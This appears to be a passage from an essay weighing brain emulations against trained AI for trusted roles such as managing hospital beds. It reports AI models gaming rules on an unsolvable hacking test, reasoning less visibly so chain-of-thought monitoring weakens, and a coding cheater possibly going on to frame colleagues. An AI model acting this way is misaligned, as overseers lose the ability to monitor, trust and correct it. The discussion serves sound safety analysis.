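Developers could do much more about a trained AI's faults than about an emulation's. They could test the AI on every recorded hospital emergency and retrain it if they disliked the results. Three million tokens of advice changed Claude's behaviour, but the only obvious equivalent for an emulation is talking to her. Editing her simulated brain directly might break something else, and most of the tests that would reveal the damage could wrong her if she is a person. Tests could also wrong a trained AI if it had interests of its own, but fewer people would be sure that it did.

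Making the engineer more intelligent would be even riskier, because such a large change could easily affect what she cares about. AI developers have at least built many networks of different sizes and compared how they behave.

Their tests are far from reliable. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model breaks them. Inspection may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on reading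 networks' internal activity directly.

The best defense of emulations is that tests cover only the situations in which somebody runs them. In new situations, an accurate emulation should still respond as the engineer would, whereas a trained AI, like an imitation model, may not behave as it did before. We also know a good deal about how people go wrong. A corrupt engineer takes bribes, hides her mistakes or gives contracts to her cousin, and auditors know to look for these things. A trained AI may go wrong in less familiar ways. For example, one that cheated on a coding exercise might also start to frame colleagues, and hardly anyone would think to check for that.

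In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth suggests that a typical person may find it very hard to build a smarter agent that shares her aims without building it around an emulation of her. An AI that kept learning what she wanted would need an increasingly detailed model of her, until the model was in effect a copy. Wyeth considers some apparent counterexamples. Parents care about their children without being copies of them, but they also shape their children's values to suit their own. Close friends are partly aligned, but Wyeth thinks a large part of friendship is being able to imagine each other's minds in detail.

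This would be a strong argument for emulation if true, but Wyeth offers it as a hypothesis and knows of no airtight proof. It also sets a very high standard. A city needs a hospital manager that allocates beds fairly, doesn't lie about it and lets people correct its mistakes, but the manager doesn't have to share even most of the engineer's aims. A trained AI might meet those needs with a fairly rough model of what people want.

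Wyeth concedes that emulation would also be at a competitive disadvantage. Human brains probably use computing power inefficiently, so a company could get more work from a huge network trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, regardless of the effect on its values. Wyeth hopes that sane people would trust their own emulations more than ChatGPT and give them more of the world's computers. That might work for people choosing an agent to manage their own affairs, but the engineer's clients would be trusting someone else's emulation, and many would compare prices.

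I expect an accurate emulation of a carefully chosen engineer to be a safer choice than a trained AI for a few weeks of work at human speed, on problems like those she has handled before.

 

That advantage shrinks over the months as her simulated brain learns by rules that nobody has fully checked. After 120 rounds of pruning, it would be mostly gone, because the surviving copies may no longer resemble the person her references describe. The city would then have to judge the copies by testing them, as it would a trained AI, but with less practice and fewer ways to fix problems.

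An imitation model of the engineer would be easier to check than either. While she is alive, the city could ask her what she would have done with the last bed and compare her answer with the model's, using the tools developers use to inspect other networks. But the model is also cheap to run and easy to retrain, so its owner could change how it manages beds within a week by rewarding it for emptying them quickly.
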